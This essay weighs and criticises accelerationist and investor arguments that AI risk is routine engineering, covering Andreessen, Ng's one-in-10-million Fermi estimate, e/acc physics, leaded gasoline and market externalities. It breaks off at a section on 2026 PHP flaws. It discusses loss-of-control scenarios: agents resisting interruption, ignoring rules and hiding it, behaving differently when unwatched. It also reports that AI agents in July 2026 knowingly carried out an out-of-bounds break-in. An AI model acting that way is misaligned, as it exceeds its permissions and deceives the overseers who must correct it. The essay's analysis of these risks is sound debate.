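# Accelerationists and tech investors who treat AI safety as routine engineering

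## What the view says and who holds it

The engineering view is that the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) resemble those of earlier technologies, and that developers handle them best in the same way, by building the system, finding its faults and fixing them. Most people who hold this view are investors, founders and engineers in the American technology industry. They usually offer it in reply to researchers who think advanced AI could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone, and who want companies or governments to act before that can happen.

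Three claims do most of the work:

- AI is a tool without aims of its own.
- Speed and open competition make AI safer.
- People can fix the faults of AI as they appear.

Few adherents defend all three with equal energy, and some drop the idea that AI is only a tool. Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Marc Andreessen, gave the plainest short statement of the case for waiting until faults appear. He said in a July 2024 podcast that governments should regulate AI "when things start happening that do need regulation". He compared acting earlier to outlawing the first cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and that nobody can control. Masnick (2026) quotes the podcast at length and attacks it in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*.

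### The warning they answer

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and grouped the risk of human extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected scientists in the field, signed it, and the press covered it widely. Within about two weeks, Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng both published essays disagreeing with it.

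Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between two ways AI could do great harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people using AI, as when a criminal has a chatbot write the code for a break-in. Loss of control is harm that follows when an AI system acts against its developers' intent and they cannot stop or correct it in time. People who worry about loss of control are often thinking of agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. They also consider it very important to work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

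Holders of the engineering view generally accept that misuse is a real problem but doubt that loss of control is one. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI killing humanity than about some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that European lawmakers, by contrast, named both risks in a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act, which lists help with biological or nuclear weapons alongside models that copy themselves.

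### Andrew Ng

Ng, who helped start Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, and the online-course company Coursera, has the longest public record of anyone on this side. In 2015 he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might face that problem in hundreds of years, after settling the planet, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (OphilaDros, 2015), a post on an internet forum, records the remark; "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI". Several readers there noticed how limited the remark was. Ng had allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He objected that he did not know how to "productively work on that", and he named the effect of smart machines on jobs as the bigger worry.

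By June 2023 Ng had moved from saying that the danger was far off to saying that he could not see how AI would cause human extinction at all. He made this argument in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023), a letter to the readers of his education company that replied to the extinction statement of the week before. The risks he accepted were bias, unfairness, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and he set them against gains in medicine, road safety and education.

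Ng cited an odd mix of allies. Chris Manning, an AI researcher, had said that a quiet majority of the field was busy building useful software and believed that people could mitigate the risks. Emily Bender, a linguist and sharp critic of the AI industry, had called talk of doom a distraction from harms such as surveillance and labor exploitation. Ng also praised Andreessen's new essay for its history of moral panics over elevators, cars and recorded sound. His ending was more open than his title suggests. Because he respected some of the people who disagreed with him, he felt a duty to make sure he understood the risk, and he promised to talk with them and report back.

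On December 6, 2023, Ng took the argument to a forum on AI risk hosted by a group of senators in Washington. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) described AI as a general purpose technology, meaning that, like electricity, it has so many uses that it is hard to say what it is good for. He called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" and put the odds of extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century.

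### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen is an internet pioneer turned investor. His first essay on the subject, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), appeared on June 6, 2023, and is nearly 7,000 words long. It addresses five common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He agrees only with the last. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that a program is not alive and wants nothing.

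Andreessen also has a theory of why the fears spread, borrowed from economists' accounts of Prohibition in the United States. Sincere reformers, the "Baptists", demanded a ban because they believed drink was ruining society, while "bootleggers" profited from the ban. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who truly believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if new rules shut out startups and free software. He adds that attacking motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits, though he returns to motives several times.

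The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), dated October 16, 2023, is broader and much more strident. Fortune (2023) called it mainly a political-economic tract, a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. AI is one of its subjects, along with energy, markets and population. Andreessen declares his belief in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He lists enemies, which he describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. They include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible grave harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. Andreessen calls that rule "deeply immoral" and blames it for the stunted growth of nuclear power.

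### Guillaume Verdon and effective accelerationism

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen names his "patron saints", who include Adam Smith, Nietzsche, Richard Feynman and two accounts on X (formerly Twitter), @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The accounts belong to leading writers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and argues for the fastest possible growth of technology, above all AI. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. Bayeslord writes under a pseudonym.

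The name began as a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has put much effort into the dangers of AI. In a public audio conversation with Andreessen and others in March 2023, Verdon recalled that "we decided to troll them a bit" (transcribed by diyhpl.us, 2023). He thought a user called Zesty had coined the term.

Verdon and Bayeslord present the movement's theory seriously, as a list of short points, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They start from thermodynamics, describing life as matter that has arranged itself to capture energy and copy itself, and both intelligence and capitalism as faster forms of the same process. They conclude that people should help this process along, and that free markets will find the uses of a new technology better than any central authority can.

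### Where they part ways

Ng is not an accelerationist. In his Senate statement, he asked lawmakers to regulate applications of AI, such as lending tools and medical devices, but not the underlying technology. He also wanted more transparency from organizations with a very large reach, which would apply above all to the big technology platforms.

Andreessen asks for much less. He says large companies and startups should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", and he wants "no regulatory barriers" for open-source AI, which anyone may download, use and change. He wants governments to enforce the criminal law, which he thinks already covers every harmful use that anyone has proposed, and to ban any new harmful use that turns up. They should also work with companies to use AI for defense against hackers and disease. He wants the US government to help Western companies beat China to what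 he calls "absolute global dominance". The e/acc writers object to top-down control in general. They think that societies are too complicated for any regulator to steer, and that heavy rules slow progress by reducing the variety of things people try.

Ng and Andreessen disagree about jobs. Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new things, which creates jobs in new industries. Ng, who had worried about lost jobs in 2015, said in his 2023 letter that he was more worried about them than Andreessen was.

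The widest gap is between Andreessen and two people he names as patron saints, Verdon and Bayeslord, over the place of humans in the future. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", and that "all the machines work for us". Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning that they do not mind whether future minds run on brains or on chips. Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They expect that intelligence will have to move into non-biological form to spread to the stars, and they want to hasten the move. They consider insisting on the human form a prejudice, one that later ages will regard as people now regard the belief that the sun circles the earth. Only parts of e/acc are reported to hold this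 position, but those who do welcome AI as a possible successor to humanity, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's view of machines as tools that work for people.

### Their positions in 2026

The argument of 2023 resumed more forcefully in September 2026. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote that Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen recounts that days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing development of the most advanced systems.

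Ng answered in a Bloomberg TV interview, which Constantin reported on September 17, that warnings of extinction are "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. He made a similar accusation at the Senate forum in 2023, saying that large companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Constantin remarks that his wording has barely changed in three years, but she is skeptical of the accusation. Coxon's post reached 150 million views, but Constantin's outlet found that the people who posted afterward were imitating one another, not running a coordinated campaign.

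Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Ng, who put the chance of an AI doomsday at one in 10 million. According to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), Huang put it at 0% and called AI leaders irresponsible for frightening the public.

Andreessen has not changed his position on the danger. He has withdrawn neither essay, and on January 1, 2026 his firm republished the conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) had discussed the manifesto, though a reissue is weak evidence of what he thinks today. His tone about pace has shifted somewhat. In the manifesto he foresaw an "intelligence takeoff". By April 2026, according to the summary that accompanies a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thought that utopians and doomers alike expected change to come too quickly, given the messy reality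 of 8 billion people. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which Andreessen and Horowitz had backed partly for its promise to leave AI alone, made Anthropic switch off two of its models and made OpenAI limit the release of another. According to Masnick, who criticizes them for it, neither investor objected.

Verdon has not changed his view either. In July 2026 he gave a long interview to the physicist Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, for a documentary film. Its chapters begin with "Accelerate or Die" and go on to the movement's physics and a debate about pausing AI. He and Bayeslord covered much the same topics four years earlier.

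The people on this side also have money at stake. Huang's company sells the chips. AI is central to many of the startups that Andreessen invests in, as Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, published the day Andreessen's first essay came out. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Ng as managing general partner of the investment firm AI Fund. Verdon founded Extropic, a computing startup that Lonsdale mentions when introducing him in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*.

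## The claim that AI is a tool without aims of its own

If AI cannot have aims, no AI will ever decide to turn on people, and the remaining dangers are misuse and ordinary malfunction. Andreessen makes this argument most directly. Ng reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that he thinks an AI is very unlikely to adopt a deadly goal.

### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen argues that AI is "math – code – computers", a program that takes input, processes it and generates output, and that people build, own and control. Animals and humans fight, he says, because billions of years of evolution prepared them for "the battle for the survival of the fittest". A program has no such history, so he concludes that it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He therefore calls it a category error to think otherwise. Philosophers use that term for crediting something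 with a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as saying that a day of the week has a weight.

Later that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he argued that evolution works through conflict, so living things have a deep genetic drive to fight. He said people build machine intelligence as a tool, and it has only "what we design into it".

The interviewer raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Andreessen answered that the story requires an AI clever enough to evade every control and manufacture its own chips, yet too stupid to see that paperclips are not all that matters. His opponents rely on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that you can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. Andreessen called the thesis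 sleight of hand. The interviewer suggested that Andreessen's own position seemed rather similar, since he expected a machine with superhuman intelligence and no drives. Andreessen compared the thesis to Marxist talk of false consciousness and moved on.

Andreessen never properly answered that objection, and it is a good one. In Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, he himself said that having sophisticated capabilities is different from having sophisticated intentions, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If great ability does not bring good judgment about ends, a genius AI could still care only about paperclips.

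Andreessen has kept to his account of what AI is. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a podcast his firm posted in August 2025, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss why people should understand AI as code.

### Goals without life

His critics agree that AI is math and code. They dispute the step from "not alive" to "no goals".

Wanting something can mean feeling a desire for it or steering toward it. A thermostat feels nothing, and an engineer can describe it in one line of math, but it keeps a room at 20 degrees by turning the heating back on when somebody opens a window. A chess program feels no desire to win, but it still chooses moves that help it win. Loss of control requires only the second kind of wanting. *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article* similarly objects that an AI without explicit volition can still act against human aims.

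Training can produce goal-directed behavior that nobody wrote into the program. Developers of a language model start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers. They have it predict the next word of a text, measure the error with a formula called the loss function, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. The network learns grammar and logic because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. Developers then usually train the model on tasks, reinforcing whatever behavior led to success. On a long task, that can include making plans, trying another approach when one fails, and getting the files and permissions the task requires.

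So it is misleading to say that an AI has only what people design into it. Developers choose the score and find out afterward what the training produced. Andreessen told Stratechery that anyone can buy textbooks that explain the math. That is true, but the textbooks cover the training procedure, not what a particular set of billions of trained numbers will do.

Part of his point about evolution still holds. Evolution rewarded fighting and survival, while developers mostly reward useful answers, so there is little reason to expect an AI to have an animal's taste for conquest. But the paperclip story does not depend on such a taste. An AI can finish almost any long task more easily if it has more access and nobody switches it off, so one that developers have trained hard to finish tasks might resist interruption without hatred or fear of death.

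The literary scholar Alan Jacobs makes a different criticism in notes on a copy of the 2023 essay, calling its argument a bait and switch. Near the start, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" and provides "the machine version of infinite love". Several pages later he describes AI as mere code that wants nothing. Jacobs also guesses that Andreessen would say the chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife was only processing language and was not really trying to do anything.

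Andreessen could reasonably reply that he meant compassionate behavior, not compassionate feelings. But this defense undermines his comparison of AI to a toaster. If a machine can act compassionately without feeling anything, it can also do damage by acting with hostility, even though it feels none.

Jacobs also doubts that people control AI as firmly as Andreessen says. He points out that chatbots have invented court rulings and insisted they were real, though nobody designed them to. Jacobs himself sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he complains that Andreessen promised to judge the idea on its merits and then called its believers a cult.

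### Asking for a test

Andreessen also argues that the fear of AI is unscientific. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asks. He also asks what would refute it and how anyone would know that danger was close, and he says the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!" Ng made a similar argument to the senators. He wrote that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and that he could no more disprove them than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and wipe us out.

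It is fair to ask for a test of the idea that an AI could have hostile goals, but the request conflicts with the charge that the idea is a category error. If the idea is a confusion about words, no test could bear on it, and it is odd to blame believers for failing to propose one. Asking for a test makes sense only if the idea is coherent, in which case it might be true.

Andreessen in effect conceded that the claim was testable when his Stratechery interviewer asked what would change his mind. He answered by asking about the AI systems of the day: "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?"

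Whether an AI seizes control of computers is a better test than whether it declares itself emperor, because a seizure of computers could show up early and on a small scale, while the declaration would settle the argument too late to help anyone. Researchers can also break the test into narrower questions, such as whether an agent ignores an explicit rule that keeps it from finishing a task, whether it hides having done so, and whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. No such experiment can show that AI will kill everyone, but a long run of clean results should reduce that fear, and bad results should increase it. Ng's comparison with aliens fails here because researchers can study an AI in a test environment.

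### The record of false alarms

Both men also appeal to history. Andreessen writes that "every new technology that matters", from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a moral panic, meaning a contagious fear that the technology will ruin society or destroy the world. His evidence comes from the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about inventions that frightened people. Its makers present it as a cure for fear of the new, and its funders support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". Ng cited the site in his Senate statement. In a post that the site's newsletter reprints as an endorsement, he wondered whether the site would feature statements about AI and extinction once the alarm died down.

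Andreessen grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a moral panic can start from a legitimate concern. Ng says that the internet and social media brought significant downsides along with their benefits. Both still use past panics as a reason to discount the present fear, but the record of those panics cannot justify doing so.

If newspapers had printed 1,000 serious warnings about new technologies over a century and half had come true, a collection of the false alarms would hold 500 clippings. If only ten had come true, it would hold 990. Either way, the collection would contain only mistakes, so a reader who saw nothing else could not tell how often the warnings were right. To learn anything about AI from the record, you would need to know that share. Jacobs asks in his notes whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a technology's bad outcomes and, if so, where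 those people are in the Pessimists Archive.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized this kind of argument in 2024 after seeing a version that said AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee was fine. He lists dangers that people took too lightly until the harm was well underway, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. He argues that anyone who uses old panics as a guide must first show that panics are more common than ignored dangers. He thinks that no one has shown this and that it may be impossible to show.

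Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. He once liked the story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard discovered how they could work. But one failed prediction of impossibility is almost no evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible.

*Techno-Optimism Archive* (Łukasik, 2026) is a recent collection with the opposite slant. It gathers old press reports that promised new technologies would solve major social, political and economic problems. It is useful for historians but has the same limitation, because Łukasik selected the reports for their optimism.

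### Leaded gasoline

An early warning about leaded gasoline proved correct. In the early 1920s General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that improved engine performance. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that it could seriously threaten public health. According to The Nation, sales began in 1923, and the first deaths from poisoning occurred that year at a plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* that at a refinery in Bayway, in the same state, 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died.

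On April 21, 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in a speech that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. At a federal hearing on May 20, he added that hardly any doctor would recognize a mild case in someone who had inhaled the lead. Mielke (2018) recounts in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* that the authorities did not heed his warnings and that use of the additive was nearly universal by 1950.

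The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a limit on lead in gasoline on health grounds on February 23, 1972. Its officials believed that the Clean Air Act let them act without irrefutable evidence of harm, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. EPA press releases announced a required phase-out on November 28, 1973, and its final step on January 29, 1996. Between 1976 and 1995, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than 90%. Angrand and colleagues note that bans on lead in household paint and plumbing may have helped, but the decline closely followed the yearly cuts in gasoline lead.

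Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's speech. The worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to an estimate in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme.

Henderson's warning about lead bears on Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. Mielke writes that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough quantities of lead to understand what the additive was doing to health and the environment. In 1925, science could not yet prove harm to the general public, but Henderson was right. One correct warning does not show that the warnings about AI are correct, any more than the old panics show that they are wrong. But lead did harm without having aims, so even if Andreessen were right that AI has none, he would still have to show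 separately that it is safe.

### Ng's one in 10 million

Ng wanted to replace vague fears with numbers. In his Senate statement, Ng recommended the Fermi estimate, a rough figure reached by guessing the parts of a problem and multiplying them. He applied it to one way that AI might cause human extinction within 100 years. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%), other leading AIs fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%), and it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1%). The multiplication is

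0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

which is the one in 10 million he gave the senators. At that rate, Ng remarks, humanity could expect to last about a billion years before AI destroyed it in this way.

He called the calculation hypothetical and meant it to illustrate a method. He said some of his assumptions were debatable, such as that the rogue AI would be one of the top systems, but he still concluded that the risk was "vanishingly small".

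Ng's approach is incompatible with Andreessen's argument that the idea of a rogue AI is a category error, because Ng assigns the scenario a probability. His example is a version of the paperclip problem in which people ask an AI to reduce carbon emissions and it decides the best way is to wipe out humans.

The 0.1% figure most needs defending. Spread evenly over a century, it means a chance of about one in 100,000 each year that any leading AI picks such a goal. Ng's main reason for the estimate is that advanced AI systems are "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law and not cause harm. He also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that AI is already very good at avoiding accidental harm.

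This is a decent answer to one old fear, that a powerful AI would take an instruction literally because it did not understand what people meant. A model that can explain why nobody wants emissions cut by mass murder is unlikely to make that mistake out of ignorance. But an AI can know a rule and still break it, as most speeding drivers do. What it does with its knowledge depends on the behavior that training reinforced, and understanding a rule well also makes it easier to get around. In July 2026, AI agents recognized that a break-in was out of bounds and went ahead with it.

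Andreessen leaves the same gap when he tells Stratechery that chatbots are "really good at moral reasoning". He offers this as proof that an AI bent on conquest would be able to think about morality. It may well prove that, but an AI's ability to argue well about ethics does not show what it will do when it has a task to finish.

Multiplying the figures raises a separate problem. To find the probability that several things all happen, you have to estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones already have:

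P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Here A is an AI going rogue, B is the other AIs failing to stop it, and C is the rogue AI gaining the means to kill everyone. An estimate of B's probability should assume that a leading system has already gone rogue. Companies train their models by similar methods on similar data, so whatever went wrong in one may have gone wrong in several. An estimate of C's probability should assume that the AI has already escaped or defeated the others, so it is probably very capable. Ng barely addresses these conditions. For B he cites society's growing ability to identify AI risks, and for C he cites the safeguards around things like nuclear weapons.

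The answer is also extremely sensitive to the guesses. The right-hand figures below are illustrative and not based on measurement, but many people who worry about AI would not find them far-fetched.

| Step | Ng's figure | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI goes rogue | 0.1% | 10% |
| Other AIs fail to stop it | 1% | 50% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1% | 10% |
| All three happen | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 |

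The result rises 50,000-fold. Even a reader who accepts Ng's other two figures, but gives the other AIs a 50% chance of stepping in, gets one in 200,000, which is 50 times his answer.

Ng, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, warns that people overestimate the odds of disasters they can picture. He may be right, but Astral Codex Ten points out that someone can usually answer an argument from bias by naming a bias in the other direction, such as the habit of ignoring problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. Fermi estimates can also mislead, because anyone who splits a story into enough steps and gives each a modest probability will arrive at a tiny number.

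Finally, Ng estimated the risk from only one path to extinction. Several AIs might go rogue together, or people might hand over control gradually until they could not take it back. A smaller system might do the damage, as Ng acknowledges. Terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, which he discusses separately without giving a figure. Even if his one in 10 million were a sound upper limit for the path he chose, it would not be an upper limit on the total risk. Ng asked the senators to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to do this work more thoroughly, by listing realistic scenarios and estimating the odds of each.

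## The claim that speed and open competition make AI safer

Someone can accept that AI might pursue harmful goals and still think slowing its development is a mistake. On this view, more capable AI will cure diseases, catch criminals and expose the weaknesses of other systems, so the fastest route to safety is to build more of it and let many companies compete. Andreessen and the e/acc writers devote most of their effort to this claim.

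### The manifesto's argument

Andreessen begins by arguing that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He then goes further and claims that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". His examples include electric light, vaccines and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops that reduced hunger in the 20th century.

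In this view, markets correct the errors. Companies can see from prices what people want, and a seller whose customers stay away "either learns and changes" or goes out of business. Andreessen, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that no central planner could gather the knowledge that buyers and sellers have between them.

AI matters so much to him because he sees it as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that would have saved them was blocked.

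Murder is the wrong word. By that standard an investor who funds a photo app instead of a malaria drug is a murderer too. But the cost of delay is real, and you can compare it with the risk. Imagine that advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year delay costs a million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives on average than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

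1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125%.

Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is far below that threshold, so anyone who accepts it as the whole risk should side with Andreessen. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is at least 800 times the threshold, so a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only a small part of the risk. Andreessen can skip the comparison because he thinks the risk is zero. His charge of murder therefore depends on his earlier argument that AI cannot have aims.

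The manifesto also fits badly with engineering practice. Andreessen claims that technology has faced a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names that include "risk management" and "trust and safety". Engineers routinely manage risk, for example by making a bridge stronger than its expected load or testing an aircraft part until it breaks. Trust and safety teams at internet companies find and fix problems such as fraud, spam and child abuse after a product is released. Andreessen may object only to bureaucratic or censorious uses of these terms, and he praises "testing ideas empirically" elsewhere, but he doesn't draw that distinction.

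Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) cited the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a current example of growth without risk management. It acknowledged that Andreessen's firm, a16z, had not invested in FTX. The manifesto's web page ends with a legal notice from a16z warning investors that they could lose their entire investment.

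### Nuclear power and the precautionary principle

Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power". He cites no source for this, and in place of references he lists people he calls patron saints.

Legal scholars generally give a different history, tracing the principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which used the word *Vorsorge*, roughly "foresight", to justify limits on pollution before anyone had full proof of harm. West Germany was building reactors at the time. Governments later wrote the idea into agreements on pollution in the North Sea and, in 1992, into the Rio Declaration on the environment. In the United States, new orders for reactors stopped in the late 1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

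Andreessen's point is stronger than the history he gives for it. Opponents of nuclear power did use precautionary arguments, and people died from air pollution in countries that burned coal instead. But with leaded gasoline, the authorities waited for proof of harm, and people died because of the delay. A sensible rule has to handle both cases by comparing the likely harm of acting with the likely harm of waiting. Some defenders of the manifesto say that he is attacking only a version of the precautionary principle that has become a bias toward doing nothing. That would be a reasonable target, but he would still have to make the comparison for AI.

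### The argument from physics

Verdon and Bayeslord reach much the same advice by a stranger route. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs and gives off more of that energy. Behind his proposal is a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form,

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(D/kT),

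where D is the energy that the process wastes as heat, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. Because D is in the exponent, a process that gives off a lot of heat is almost impossible to undo.

From this, Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and disperses it. In their view, intelligence speeds this up by making it possible to notice patterns that lead to more resources, capitalism does so by moving resources to the companies that use them best, and AI is the next step. They hope to follow what they call the "will of the universe" by helping this process along.

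The physics supports much less than this. The theorem relates the probability of a process to the probability of its reverse, and it does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use. England's extension of this result to the origin of life is a hypothesis.

A bigger problem is that something isn't good just because nature tends toward it. A forest fire, for example, is very effective at turning usable energy into waste heat. One reader made the same point in a comment under the notes, with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines on the grounds that the universe wants the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body to feed younger living things.

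The notes also contain little about whether fast progress is safe for people. They discuss the worry that the future might belong to "zombie" intelligences, which think without being conscious, and claim that zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence for this, and bacteria have thrived for billions of years, presumably with little consciousness.

### Markets and bystanders

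The case for markets does not depend on the physics. Its main weakness is that markets correct only the mistakes that buyers notice and care about. Andreessen says that a willing buyer and a willing seller trade only if both benefit. Sales of leaded gasoline met that condition, because drivers got smoother engines and refiners got paid, but the lead also got into the blood of children who had bought nothing. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and the usual remedies are taxes, rules and lawsuits.

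AI companies face the same incentive. If a safety test would cost a company $100 million in lost time, and skipping it creates a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage, the expected damage is $500 million and the test is well worth running. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, and it saves money by skipping the test. Even a company that is liable for all the damage can't pay more than it is worth. Competition strengthens the incentive to skip the test, because a company that runs it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

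The best e/acc reply is that regulators also make mistakes, and that their mistakes are harder to escape. According to the notes, officials work from crude models, and information degrades on its way up to them. If the people at the top are wrong or corrupt, everyone below suffers. Competing companies try different things and fail separately. Verdon and Bayeslord base their preference for variety on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variation in fitness among its members.

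This is a strong reply for ordinary products, and a good reason to distrust any plan that gives one group control of all advanced AI. But it works only when failures are small enough for others to survive and learn from. If a single failure could harm everyone, more variety means more chances of the worst case. If five developers each have an independent 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5% a year. With fifty, it is about 4.9% (1 − 0.999^50).

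An accelerationist can answer that the other forty-nine would have powerful AI too and could stop the one that failed. That depends on whether AI helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

### AI as a defense against AI

Andreessen proposes to answer misuse with existing criminal law and AI-based defenses. Criminal law is a weaker remedy than it sounds, because it deters only people who expect to be caught, and many hackers work for foreign governments or under their protection. Most serious crimes also require intent. If someone tells an AI to break into a bank, a court knows whom to punish, but it is much less clear what crime a developer has committed if an agent breaks in without being told to.

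The argument that AI helps defenders is stronger. Ng told the senators that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender", who can find a flaw and fix it permanently. He cited open-source software as evidence, since anyone can inspect it and its maintainers patch it quickly, and he expected open-source AI to be safer for the same reason.

The comparison between software and AI models is weak. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can usually point to the faulty lines and rewrite them. Nobody can do that with the billions of numbers in a trained model, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

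Ng also conceded an exception to his rule, which is that a hostile state might use advanced AI to find security holes that a regional bank without comparable AI cannot. He wanted investment in AI-based defenses and wanted the government to spread good security practices quickly, so his optimism about defenders depends partly on public action.

He made a different argument about biological weapons. He said the laboratory work would remain very hard even with an AI's advice, and he expected an early warning because drug companies would be producing cheap new cures before a poorly funded terrorist could design a deadly organism. But that warning might come too late, since a new drug needs years of trials before anyone can sell it. A terrorist could skip the trials, and might only want to copy an existing germ.

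### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Ng's claim about software got a large test in 2026. Researchers working with AI found two flaws in the programming language PHP, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP.

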